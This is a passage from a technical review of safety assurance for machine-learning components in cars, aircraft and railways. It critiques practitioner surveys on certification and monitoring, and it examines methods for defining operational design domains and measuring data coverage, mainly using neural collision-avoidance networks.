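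The 24 per cent figure is even weaker evidence about AI components. Thirty-eight respondents described 58 autonomous components, of which only about seven (12 per cent) used machine learning. Explicit rules accounted for 35 per cent, planning systems for 22 per cent and statistical or filtering methods for 18 per cent. The certification questions also went to people who had used model-based engineering on a project with no autonomous component. The figure therefore mostly reflects conventional software, for which engineers can write a specification and test against it.

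Respondents may also have used "certification" loosely. Those who answered yes named NASA standards, a guide to configuring computers securely, and internal company standards. A company that checks its product against its own standard, however demanding, has not obtained a formal finding from an authority or accredited body. If certification required such a finding, the rate would probably be lower.

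### What a low certification rate can mean

Many of the other 76 per cent of systems may not have needed certification. A space agency decides for itself whether the software on an uncrewed probe is good enough to fly, whereas an aviation authority has to approve an airliner. For cars, the law differs between countries: makers in the United States declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, while in Europe an authority has to approve a type of car before its maker can sell it. Two engineers with equally careful safety processes could therefore give opposite answers about certification.

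A project may also be too early in its development for certification. Half of the 34 people who stated their role in the survey had done research, and work on a research prototype normally ends before anyone applies for a certificate. The team that tested its runway detector on synthetic images would have to answer no to a question about certification, but this would not be a fault in its work.

The third possibility is that a product needs a certificate but no standard sets out how to earn one. Engineers complained about this in interviews, and Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suggest it as a reason for the low rate. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning after they had collected their answers, and the IEEE's standard on fail-safe design of autonomous systems followed in 2024. The explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the respondents for their reasons.

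The published table for certification lists only "yes" and "no". The survey's question on verifying autonomous functions also offered "not applicable", which 22 per cent chose. If the certification question had no such option, respondents who needed no certificate had to answer "no" or leave it blank.

Suppose, for example, that 100 projects include 40 research prototypes, 30 products that need no certificate and 20 products whose makers have not yet applied for one. The remaining ten teams have applied, and eight have succeeded. The survey question would give a certification rate of 8 per cent, although 80 per cent of applicants got their certificate. If only one of the ten had succeeded, the rate would be 1 per cent. In both cases, 90 of the 100 projects never applied, so most of the gap between the survey rate and 100 per cent has nothing to do with how hard certification is.

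The remedy for a lack of certification depends on the reason for it. Research prototypes need no remedy, and young products need time and money. A single company can do little about a missing standard, which is a problem for regulators and standards bodies. In 2025, Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues were working on a repeat of the survey to learn whether the challenges and the use of machine learning had changed over six years. Asking the same questions again would show whether the certification rate had risen since guidance appeared. To explain a rise, the researchers would also have to ask whether each product needed a certificate and how far its development had progressed.

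### Verification and the question of percentages

More respondents had verified their systems than had certified them. Thirty-six people said which qualities they had checked.

| Quality checked | Share of 36 respondents |
|---|---|
| Performance | 83% |
| Correctness | 78% |
| Robustness | 61% |
| Safety | 56% |
| Security | 11% |

The figure for safety looks low, given that 84 per cent of the larger group said a failure would be at least "major". Some of the 36 may have worked on less critical systems, and others may have counted a test of an emergency stop as a test of correctness. In the paper's recommendations, the figure for security is 4 per cent instead of 11. Since 11 per cent of 36 is four people, somebody probably mistook the count for a percentage.

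Of the 32 people who answered a separate question on whether they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions, 56 per cent said yes, 22 per cent said no, and the rest chose "not applicable". Excluding the last group, 72 per cent said yes. Only 19 per cent had specifically verified the software, models or data they reused from earlier projects, although 25 per cent reported faults that came from reuse.

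Survey questions that allow several answers are harder to interpret, because a percentage may refer to respondents or to answers. In *Adopting Artificial-Intelligence Systems in Manufacturing*, May, Cassel and colleagues asked 26 manufacturing practitioners for their company's main industries and received 48 answers, 20 of them for manufacturing. The paper reports this as 42 per cent, the share of answers, although 77 per cent of respondents chose manufacturing.

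Something similar seems to have happened to the runtime monitoring figures in the West Virginia and NASA survey. Thirty-four people chose from a list of ways to handle an error in an autonomous component. Notifying a human operator received 30 per cent, handing control to the operator 20, letting the component take its own action 16, adapting the mission 14, treating the error like any system failure 14, and taking control away from the operator 3. These add up to 97 per cent, with two "other" answers making up the rest, and no whole number of people out of 34 rounds to 30 per cent.

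A total of 70 ticks, 21 of them for notifying the operator, would reproduce every published figure. Those 21 would be 62 per cent of the respondents, about twice the printed percentage. A few other totals also fit, but in all of them more than half the respondents notified an operator.

The same caution applies to the figures on how these teams monitored their components. The most common method was checking that variables stayed within set ranges, at 29 per cent. Monitoring requirements accounted for 21 per cent, and checking that a commanded action had the intended effect for 16 per cent. The order is probably right, but the share of people using each method is likely to be higher than these figures. Range checks, like those for the runway detector's distance and approach angle, work the same way whether or not the component learned from data.

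### Monitoring machine-learning systems

More recent surveys on learned components have mostly covered software that runs on servers. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) had 91 respondents. The researchers recruited 63 through social media and direct messages and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. More than three quarters of the respondents were in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Education was the field they named most often, and cloud services were the most common place to run a model. Only 6 per cent of the answers about deployment were edge devices, such as a car's computer, which process data near its source.

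Seventy per cent had experienced problems with a system in operation. Of the problems they mentioned, 38 per cent concerned the quality of the model's output, for instance because the incoming data had changed since training. Slow responses made up 25 per cent, infrastructure problems such as overloaded servers 14 per cent, security and privacy 11 per cent, and fairness 8 per cent.

Seventy-seven per cent of respondents said they monitored their systems. Of all respondents, 47 per cent used automated methods, 19 per cent manual checks and 9 per cent user feedback, while 2 per cent combined several methods. The choice of method did not visibly vary with experience. About three quarters of those who monitored had run into problems in operation, compared with about half of those who did not. Monitoring probably didn't cause the extra problems, since people who have had a failure have a reason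 to install a monitor, and people without a monitor may not notice that anything is wrong.

An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which the 2025 paper summarises, found that most models in operation went unmonitored. The two results need not conflict, because the earlier survey counted models rather than people. If every engineer runs five models and monitors only one, every engineer does some monitoring, but 80 per cent of the models go unmonitored.

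Some of the monitoring that respondents described would also be of limited use in a vehicle. To detect drift, a change in the incoming data over time, they compared distributions. One method they used, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, could be applied to the brightness of the runway detector's images:

D = max |F_train(x) − F_live(x)|

F_train(x) is the share of training images with a brightness of at most x, and F_live(x) is the same share among recent images. If 20 per cent of the training images are darker than some value but 70 per cent of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.5, and the engineers know that the camera is working in poorer light than they planned for. Because the test needs a batch of recent images, a maintenance team can use it to learn that last month's flights were unusually dark, but a pilot cannot use it to decide whether to trust the runway shown on the display now.

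Response times differ just as much. About 40 per cent of respondents needed three days or longer to find and fix a problem. This may be acceptable for a system that recommends films, but an emergency brake has a fraction of a second to respond, so its monitor has to choose a fallback without waiting for anybody to investigate. A figure such as "77 per cent monitor" therefore does not measure how many AI components in cars or aircraft have a runtime monitor that can do this.

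Only 34 per cent of the 91 respondents (about 31 people) described obstacles to monitoring. Of the obstacles they mentioned, 40 per cent concerned the effort of running monitors, including false alarms, the cost of storing data and the time needed to learn new tools. Another 31 per cent concerned setting up the monitors, since teams had to decide what to measure and where to set the alarm thresholds. Connecting monitors to existing systems made up 21 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent were problems with data, such as having no correct answers to compare the outputs with.

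That last figure may understate a difficulty for safety-critical systems. A shop learns fairly soon whether a customer bought the recommended product, but a car that drives past a pedestrian it failed to detect may never receive any sign of the mistake.

### Failures that nobody notices

Engineers call such a mistake a silent failure because the component gives a wrong answer without raising an error. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 30 practitioners picked their five main challenges with models in operation. Nineteen picked silent failure, more than any other challenge. Seventeen picked out-of-distribution data, and 17 picked a lack of transparency. Only four picked input validation, such as checking that an image has the right format and size, which conventional software handles well.

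The sample was small and partly self-selected. Eighty-five people agreed to take part, 33 finished, and the researchers kept the 30 with relevant experience, although three of those had never put a model into operation. The researchers were also developing their own safeguards against out-of-distribution inputs and other faults, and used the survey to test interest in them. People who had struggled with such faults may have been more willing to complete the 25-minute survey.

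Nineteen respondents learned from users that a model was not working properly, and 16 learned from monitoring tools. Relying on users makes sense for the health and education applications that many respondents built, where a user can complain and try again. The runway detector's user is a pilot on approach, who may have little time to notice that the display is wrong.

Some teams give up on detecting drift. For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners, mostly in finance, online retail and information technology. Several found drift detectors unreliable because the alarms came too late or were triggered by changes that made no difference to the model. They preferred to retrain on a schedule or whenever enough new data had arrived. One retrained a forged-document detector after every 50 new forgeries, and another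 updated a recommendation system every week.

The researchers then asked 50 practitioners, recruited through Prolific, how far they agreed with this and other findings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the statement on drift averaged 4.00. It combined two claims, that drift is a critical concern and that teams often skip detection and retrain instead, so someone who strongly agreed with the first and was unsure about the second could still have chosen 4. All the other statements also scored close to 4 or above, which may mean that the interviews were accurate or that people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

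Scheduled retraining carries little risk when a bad update loses a few sales and the company can return to the previous version within minutes. In a train or an aircraft, the retrained network is a new component, and the evidence collected for the old one no longer fully applies, so weekly updates would require weekly verification. One of Wang and colleagues' respondents warned that new data does not necessarily make a better model. In a safety-critical product, somebody has to check whether the retrained model is better before each release.

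### From expectations to operation

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports the oldest of these questionnaires and the one most clearly aimed at safety-critical work. It followed six workshops with the Swedish car industry, and 49 practitioners answered it in July and August 2017. Twenty worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace, with smaller groups in railways, process industries and government or military work. Twenty-nine expected machine learning in safety-critical applications to become important to their organisation, and the same number said their organisation considered such features particularly hard to verify and validate. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared.

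These answers were largely expectations, since none of the 49 respondents called themselves an expert in machine learning and eight said they knew nothing about it. Some of those expectations were right. Twenty-nine respondents rated robustness as extremely important, more than for any other challenge on the list, and the group considered simulated test cases the most promising solution. In the group interviews on driving a few years later, engineers were using simulation heavily and arguing about how much it proved.

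The workshops discussed a more concrete case, a camera that detects animals on the road. It should not miss an elk, but it also should not mistake a shadow for an animal and make the vehicle brake, which could cause a rear-end collision. Car and truck makers wondered whether images taken from the height of a car could train a detector for a truck. Participants also asked whether they could treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure under ISO 26262, with a target rate, and what complete test coverage could mean for a neural network. One of their proposals was a runtime monitor called a "safety cage", which they suggested well before most of them had a product to use it in. It checks whether each input resembles the training data and, if not, switches to a path without machine learning.

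By 2024, many manufacturers had such products. May and colleagues sent out their questionnaire in May of that year, and 69 per cent of the 26 respondents agreed that AI was part of their company's daily business. Half described systems that predict when a machine or one of its parts will fail. When asked which project phases were the most challenging, 73 per cent chose data preparation, and 65 per cent chose each of deployment, operation and managing the change in how people work. The fewest chose design (27 per cent) and implementation (23 per cent). The paper's chart shows slightly different counts for two of the phases, but the ranking is the same.

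This fits the complaint that prototypes rarely become dependable products. These practitioners had less trouble building the model than preparing its data and keeping it useful afterwards. When May and colleagues asked how they dealt with the difficulties, one replied that "experience is important and [you need] a bit of luck". The survey does not show how many prototypes failed, since most respondents came from companies where at least some systems had succeeded, and nobody disagreed that their system had been worth the money. It also had no questions about certification or safety. A wrong prediction of a bearing failure usually leads to a repair or a few hours of lost production, so a system can be worthwhile with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a brake.

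### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Time of answers | Respondents | Share in safety-critical work | Question and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | July–August 2017 | 49 practitioners, mostly in Europe | All, by the survey's design | Organisation well prepared to verify and validate machine learning: 10 of 49 |
| Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues | April–June 2019 | 110 in autonomy or model-based engineering | 45% catastrophic or hazardous, 39% major (97 answers) | System went through certification: 24% of 41. Autonomous functions specifically verified: 56% of 32 |
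| May and colleagues | From May 2024 | 26 in manufacturing | Not asked | Deployment among the most challenging phases: 65% |
| *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* | Published 2025 | 91 in machine learning | Not given | Monitor their systems: 77% |
| Abdelkader and colleagues | Published 2025 | 30 in machine learning | Not given | Silent failure among the top five challenges: 19 of 30 |
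| Wang and colleagues | Published 2026 | 50 in AI | Not given | Teams often retrain instead of detecting drift: average agreement 4.00 out of 5 |

The two surveys with many respondents in safety-critical work are the oldest, and machine learning was still rare in the systems they covered. The newer ones reached people who work with learned components every day, but mostly on products that cannot injure anyone. It would therefore be a mistake to combine "24 per cent certified" with "77 per cent monitored" to describe one industry.

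None of the six questionnaires was about operational design domains (ODDs), and only a few answers bear on them. In the 2019 survey, an uncertain environment caused moderate or major difficulty for 57 per cent of the autonomous components, second only to system complexity. Uncertain operating conditions were also the most common difficulty in reusing software, reported by 40 per cent of 29 respondents. An engineer who reuses a component on another spacecraft has to know the conditions it was designed for. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues accordingly recommend defining the "operational envelope" early in a project.

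Even the vocabulary could make answers to a survey on ODDs unreliable. When Abdelkader and colleagues asked which technical terms were hard to understand or explain, "out-of-distribution data" and "model uncertainty" were among the hardest. In the interviews of 2022, most engineers accepted the standard definition of an ODD but called it incomplete. If a questionnaire asked only whether a team had defined its ODD, one engineer might say yes because of a line about good weather, while another might say no because a 40-page description still lacked road conditions.

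## Methods for defining an operational design domain and showing coverage

Researchers and standards bodies have begun to supply the methods that engineers said they lacked for writing an operational design domain (ODD) and checking whether their data cover it. Most of the worked examples come from the German Aerospace Center's Institute for AI Safety and Security, and most of those concern the same kind of product.

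That product is an airborne collision-avoidance system. Airliners already carry equipment that detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. Its planned successor, ACAS X, needs more memory than current aircraft computers have, so researchers have trained neural networks to give similar advice using less memory. One network, VerticalCAS, advises on climbing and descending, and another, HorizontalCAS, advises on turning. Their inputs are a few numbers, such as the height difference between two aircraft and the seconds left until they are closest. An ODD is much easier to write for such a network than for a runway detector, which has to handle any image from its camera.

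### From the concept of operations to the component

Teams traditionally write an ODD by asking experts. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, divides this work into steps that a team can follow and a reviewer can check. The team starts with a concept of operations, which describes the current system, the reason for changing it, the proposed system, the division of tasks between people and machine, and typical situations of use.

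The team then describes the operating conditions of the whole system with a taxonomy, a tree of attributes that branches into scenery, environment and moving objects. The team enters the permitted values of each attribute in a table, whose format Werner adapted from the road-vehicle standard ISO 34503. Engineers then split the system into functions and assign these to components. They write the ODD for the AI component only after this step. To do so, they go through the system's attributes one at a time, keep those that affect the component, and work out how each appears in the component's input.

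For the runway detector, the team would use the taxonomy as a reminder to consider the runway surface, fog and vehicles on the runway. In the last step, the team converts distance into size in the image. If the camera sees 30 degrees across its 512 pixels, a runway 30 metres wide takes up about 190 pixels from 150 metres away but only five from 5.6 kilometres. An engineer who sees the five-pixel figure may want a shorter range or a better camera, even though the range of distances looked harmless in the description of the aircraft.

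Werner tried the steps on pyCASX, an open-source collision-avoidance system, and wrote separate ODDs for its vertical and horizontal networks. These were more detailed than earlier ODDs for the same use and met most of the EASA requirements he had selected. However, this is one worked example in a master's thesis, and Werner was judging his own method. A more detailed ODD may also still be incomplete. Giving the same concept of operations to two teams and comparing their ODDs would be a better test. The taxonomy is probably most useful as a checklist, because having to fill in a row for a condition such as rain makes a team less likely to overlook it.

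### A life cycle for railways

DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification from 2025, applies the ODD to AI in railways. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper by engineers at the train maker Alstom, the specification sets out the steps of an ODD's life cycle and lists ten purposes for having one. One purpose is limit detection, in which the team uses the ODD to work out which sensors or data the system needs to recognise whether it is within its intended conditions. A team that does this early might discover, for example, that it has excluded fog but has no way to measure it.

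The Alstom engineers also show where the ODD fits into machine-learning work. A team collects suitable data, writes the ODD, and tests the model's robustness continuously. In operation, software compares the inputs with the ODD and the training data. A single unusual input calls for a fallback, while a lasting change may require the team to retrain the model and revise the ODD.

In aviation, EASA expects the ODD to be defined first and to guide data collection. A team that starts with the data instead knows which conditions the data covers, but may never notice what it failed to record. Defining the ODD first can lead a team to commit to conditions for which it cannot find examples.

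The paper's small example comes from a weld inspection project by Confiance.AI, a French research programme. Experts limited the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. Software can estimate all three values from the image, so an ODD exit is easy to detect. However, the model might still make errors on a new steel that reflects light differently, even when all three values are in range.

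The inspection task is industrial, but nobody's life depends directly on the camera. The Alstom engineers write that railways currently use AI only where safety is not critical, and they report no trial of the whole life cycle on a train.

### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Experts can usually give a range for each parameter, but they find it harder to say which values occur together. For example, an aircraft may fly at a certain speed and at a certain height, but never both at once. In January 2026, Christensen, Köster and colleagues proposed deriving the ODD from recordings of the system in use (*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*), and they have since revised the method.

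Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point xᵢ, surrounded by a smooth bump called a kernel. For a new condition x, the kernel's value is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

Σᵢ sets the width of the bump in each dimension. The value is 1 at the anchor point, 0.61 at a distance of one width and 0.14 at two. The method combines all N kernels into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

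The condition belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. Suppose a new approach lies one width away from each of two recorded approaches and far from all others. Its score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, it would be inside the ODD, although neither recording alone would have put it there.

The distances between the anchor points determine the widths of the kernels. Where recordings lie close together, the kernels are wide enough to bridge the gaps. Around an isolated recording the kernel is narrow, so one stray flight does not add a large region to the domain. To set the threshold, the team holds back some recordings and decides what share of future valid conditions it is willing to exclude by mistake. If the team also has examples that must stay outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearest kernels until those examples score low enough.

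Christensen and colleagues tested the method on 622,110 anchor points for VerticalCAS and 385,925 for HorizontalCAS. They already had an ODD for each, so they could compare it with the method's result on a million test conditions. Precision stayed above 99 per cent, so nearly every condition the method accepted was in the known ODD. Recall was only 59 per cent for the vertical network and 46 per cent for the horizontal one, at a threshold meant to exclude 10 per cent of valid recordings.

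The high precision is limited evidence for the method because the known ODD was a plain box of ranges, and almost any region drawn tightly around points inside a box will lie mostly inside it too. Recall was low because the recorded flights never entered large parts of the box. A designer could treat these parts as gaps to fill with new data, but using the result as a finished ODD would exclude about half the conditions that the system was meant to handle.

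In a more informative test, the team removed every record in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach, then checked whether the methods detected the hole. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points in the hole. The kernel method accepted only 4 per cent, so it can find a missing combination that nobody specified. When the team supplied points from the hole as forbidden examples, the kernel method accepted 0.6 per cent.

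Christensen and colleagues call the aviation test a real-world use case, but the data come from earlier experiments that the same institute elsewhere describes as simulations. They point out that the method finds where data are dense, which may differ from where operation is safe. If pilots in the recordings often approached too steeply, the ODD would include those approaches.

### Completeness and representativeness

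After defining an ODD, a team still has to show that its data cover the ODD. Coverage requires the data to be complete, meaning that they span the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative, meaning that conditions occur in the data about as often as the ODD prescribes.

The time needed to test every combination of conditions in an ODD grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose the runway detector's ODD has ten parameters, and engineers divide the range of each into five bins, such as five bands of brightness. There are then 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one test image per second, a team would need 113 days to cover each combination once.

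Pairwise coverage needs far fewer images. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. Every image has a value for all ten parameters, so it covers 45 of these pairs of values. At least 25 images are therefore needed in theory, and a few dozen are enough in practice.

The smaller pairwise set contains every pair of values but can miss failures that need three values at once. For example, the detector might cope with any two of a low sun, a wet runway and worn markings but fail when all three occur together. Ten parameters have 15,000 combinations of three values, and 40 images can cover at most 4,800 of them, less than a third. Even a pair that the set does contain may appear in only one image, which is little evidence of how often the detector fails there.

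The two parts of coverage also conflict. If one landing in a thousand combines a low sun with a wet runway, a representative set of 5,000 landings contains about five of them. A team that wants 100 examples in a set of that size has to include 20 times the natural share, which makes the set unrepresentative. The simplest solution is to keep one test set that follows normal operation and another that concentrates on rare combinations, and to report their results separately.

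### The VerticalCAS study

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest form of completeness. To make this practical, the method first removes combinations of bins that are impossible or harmless, then requires at least one data point for every combination that remains.

The method has five steps. Engineers first group related parameters, for example by merging the type and intensity of rain into one. They then analyse dependencies between parameters and distinguish those that follow from physics from those they can only estimate from data. Next they turn the dependencies into constraints that remove combinations of parameter values. They then divide each parameter into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more for safety. Finally, they compare the bins with the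 scenarios they have already run and list the empty ones.

VerticalCAS has five inputs, and the team divided them as follows.

| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | Up to 3,200 feet per minute either way | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate of climb or descent | Up to 3,200 feet per minute either way | 32 |
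| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possible values | 9 |

Multiplying the bin counts gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team then fixed two inputs, which left 192,000. It assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and it ignored the previous advice because this does not describe the positions of the aircraft.

The first constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet in time. With the other aircraft level, the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. The study counts a vertical distance of less than 100 feet as a near collision, so the largest relevant height difference in feet, with τ seconds left, is

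h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ)

With ten seconds left, for example, the team can ignore an aircraft more than 633 feet above or below. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole range remains relevant. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, such as when one's own aircraft is below the other and descending.

Together, the constraints reduced the 192,000 combinations by 60 per cent, to 76,416. Most of the reduction must come from the second constraint, because the aircraft are moving apart in roughly half of all combinations. The 60 per cent does not include the much larger reduction from fixing two inputs, which removed 99.7 per cent of the original space.

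The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. These covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4 per cent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained (2.6 per cent), leaving 74,415 relevant combinations with no data. The low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations had served other purposes. The list of uncovered combinations is probably the most useful result, because engineers can turn each entry into a new scenario, although the study stops before this stage. They would need fewer than 74,415 simulated flights, since each flight passes through many combinations.

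Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. The first constraint supports this fairly well, as long as the other aircraft flies level. If both aircraft can climb or descend, the gap can close twice as fast, and the whole range becomes relevant from about 13 seconds. The second constraint supports it less well. Two aircraft moving apart are safe only if the network does not tell the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft. A team testing a network should want to know what it advises in that situation, but the constraint removes it from the list.

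Leaving the previous advice out of the bins causes a similar problem, since the network uses it as an input. A bin could count as covered even though the tests missed a fault that appears only after an instruction to descend.

The case study also did not test some parts of the method. There were too few parameters to group, all the dependencies came from physics, and the team used bins of equal size instead of making them finer where safety required it. A larger ODD would need these untested steps most. The method does not cover purely categorical parameters, which have no natural order.

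Even full coverage would not show that the network's advice is correct, because a bin counts as covered whether the advice was right or wrong. The team compares this with software testing, where a test may run a faulty line of code without producing a visible error.

### Do the data follow the right distribution?

In August, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), from the same institute, addressed representativeness in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. They first choose a target distribution for each parameter, preferably from real-world data, then from simulations, physical assumptions or expert judgment, in that order. They compare the distribution of the data with the target and check completeness only if the comparison is satisfactory. They also note that EASA's guidance anticipates pairwise coverage for completeness, which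 is less than the earlier study required.

The chi-squared test, a common way to compare data with a target, adds up the differences between observed and expected counts. EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace had used it in a 2023 study of software that predicts how long equipment will last. The test was unsuitable for the collision-avoidance data because it becomes more sensitive as the dataset grows. With so many rows, it rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly.

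The team therefore used two other measures. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of data that the target assigns to bin x, and Q(x) is the share actually found there. D is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly if the target expects data in bins that are nearly empty. The other measure, Cramér's V, is based on the chi-squared statistic but corrects for the size of the dataset:

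V = √(χ² / n)

Completeness and representativeness need separate checks, as the results for relative height show. The simulations covered 93 per cent of its range and filled 90 per cent of its bins, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. D was 1.04, about twice the team's failure threshold.

It is less clear whether the data or the target was wrong. The team had no operational records available and based its targets on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small height differences, so the target for height may have been too wide. A team's knowledge of normal operation limits how well it can test representativeness, and a team with a new product has little such knowledge.

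The published values of V also need checking. For the time to closest approach, the paper gives V = 0.0013. With at most 1.97 million rows, the formula implies a χ² of at most about 3, but a test with 100 bins rejects the data only above about 123. The test did reject the data, so the team may have used a common variant of V that also divides χ² by the number of bins minus one. The printed formula would then give values about ten times higher. V for relative height would rise from 0.17, which the team rates as "good", to about 1.7, a clear failure. This would remove the disagreement between the two measures on height and weaken the team's argument that the measures complement each other.

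### Conditions that nobody named

All these methods work with a list of parameters. The runway detector's list does not include standing water, so there are no bins for it, and a team can reach 100 per cent coverage without a single image of standing water.

A further difficulty is that no practical list of parameters fully describes an image. Shuffling the pixels of a runway photograph at random would not change its average brightness or contrast, but the runway would no longer be visible. Real images differ less drastically, but a network may still rely on a texture or a pattern of shadows that no parameter describes, much as the bear classifier relied on snow.

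This objection is much weaker for VerticalCAS, which takes only five numbers as input, so the team can list every input. The conditions the team hasn't named mostly arise elsewhere, for instance in a faulty sensor that supplies a wrong height. Success with collision avoidance is therefore weak evidence that the same methods will work for cameras.

Supporters of ODDs can reply that recorded data contain conditions that experts forget. The experiment with the removed records partly supports this, since the kernel method found a gap that nobody had described to it. That gap was a combination of height and time, both of which were already in the data. Data can reveal such combinations, but not a parameter that nobody measured. For example, if the recordings of landings contain no measurement of water, a wet approach and a dry one at the same distance and angle are the same point.

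A team could instead look for gaps in the network's internal representation of the images, since that representation may reflect features that nobody named. The VerticalCAS team sees this as complementing its own method. But a learned detector of unfamiliar images needs its own training data and assurance. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their comparison for this reason, and remark that one would require another ODD. The team would then have to check that ODD for missing conditions too.

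Runtime monitoring might also help with conditions that the listed parameters miss, provided that the monitor examines the image itself and not just those parameters. It might detect glare from standing water without identifying the cause, but it could equally raise an alarm at a harmless change in the colour of the grass. Experiments are needed to establish whether such monitors help.

The remaining reply is that engineers can change the ODD. If crews report trouble on wet runways, engineers can add a parameter for water. In the example with ten parameters, an eleventh with five bins would raise the number of pairs from 1,125 to 1,375 and full combinations from about 10 million to 49 million. Someone would also have to check the old images and record whether each runway was wet. The Alstom engineers call such changes "costly and long". Revision is the only one of these replies that adds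 a missing parameter to the list, but it happens after a failure, and only if someone notices the failure and recognises its cause.

In a safety argument, coverage is best read as applying to the named conditions, and the team needs separate evidence about unexpected ones. Some of this evidence can come from interviews with experienced operators, such as the train drivers who described the strangest objects they had seen on the track, or from test flights at airports that were not used in writing the ODD.

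### An ODD for general-purpose AI

Most of these problems grow when a system has no fixed purpose. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes ODDs for general-purpose AI, such as large language models. She argues that nobody can assess such a model's risks for every possible use, just as aviation authorities approve specific aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

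Her taxonomy has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at risk. Assessors choose one application and go through the categories to find hazards. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses tumours on darker skin because the training data contained too few such cases.

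The result is closer to a structured list of hazards than to the runway detector's ranges. Software can compare a distance with a limit more easily than it can determine whether a user has started to rely on a chatbot for medical advice. Khlaaf illustrates the proposal with sample entries but does not test it on a deployed system.

### How far the methods have been tried

| Method | Source | What it has been tried on |
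|---|---|---|
| Expert derivation from the concept of operations | Werner | One worked example on open-source collision-avoidance software |
| Life cycle in DIN DKE SPEC 99004 | *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* | No trial reported; the paper's example of an ODD comes from industrial weld inspection |
| Derivation from data with kernels | Christensen and colleagues | Artificial test shapes and simulated collision-avoidance data |
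| Completeness by constraints and bins | Stefani and colleagues | Simulated data for VerticalCAS |
| Representativeness by comparing distributions | Stefani and colleagues | Simulated data for both collision-avoidance networks |
| ODD for general-purpose AI | Khlaaf | Sample entries only |

None of these publications reports any use in a certified product. The four methods tried on collision avoidance come from one institute, and the last three use the same series of simulations, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

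The same institute also used a different ODD for the vertical network in each of these three studies. Relative height ranged up to 1,500 feet either way in the completeness study, 2,800 in the study of distributions and 3,000 in the kernel study. The longest time to closest approach was 60 seconds in the first and 40 in the other two. The researchers explain in both coverage studies that they wanted to demonstrate a process and that the exact numbers mattered less, but the numbers do affect the results. Extending the height range from 1,500 to 3,000 feet would double the number of height bins if the bins stayed the same size. Because most of the simulated encounters took place near the middle of the range, the same flights would then give a coverage figure little more than half as high.

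## What testing and formal proof can establish about failure rates

Besides coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), buyers and authorities need to know how often the component fails. Engineers can test it and count the failures, or they can try to prove mathematically that certain failures never occur.

### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

The best image-recognition network that the National Academies cite classifies 97.0 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They compare this with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. They conclude that machine learning alone cannot raise accuracy from 97 per cent to 99.9999999 per cent.

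The gap is real, but the two figures have different units. The first, from a 2019 paper, is a share of images, and it counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. In aviation, one in a billion is usually the limit for catastrophic failures per flight hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a network that is wrong on 3 per cent of them makes 1,080 mistakes an hour. Most would probably do no harm in the runway detector, whose software tracks the runway from frame to frame, but a long run of mistakes could. To convert one figure into the other, an engineer has to know how many images the system processes, which mistakes matter, and whether they come in clusters.

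It may seem odd to give a network a failure rate at all, since a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image. The element of chance is which image comes next. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, and Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, both define the failure probability as

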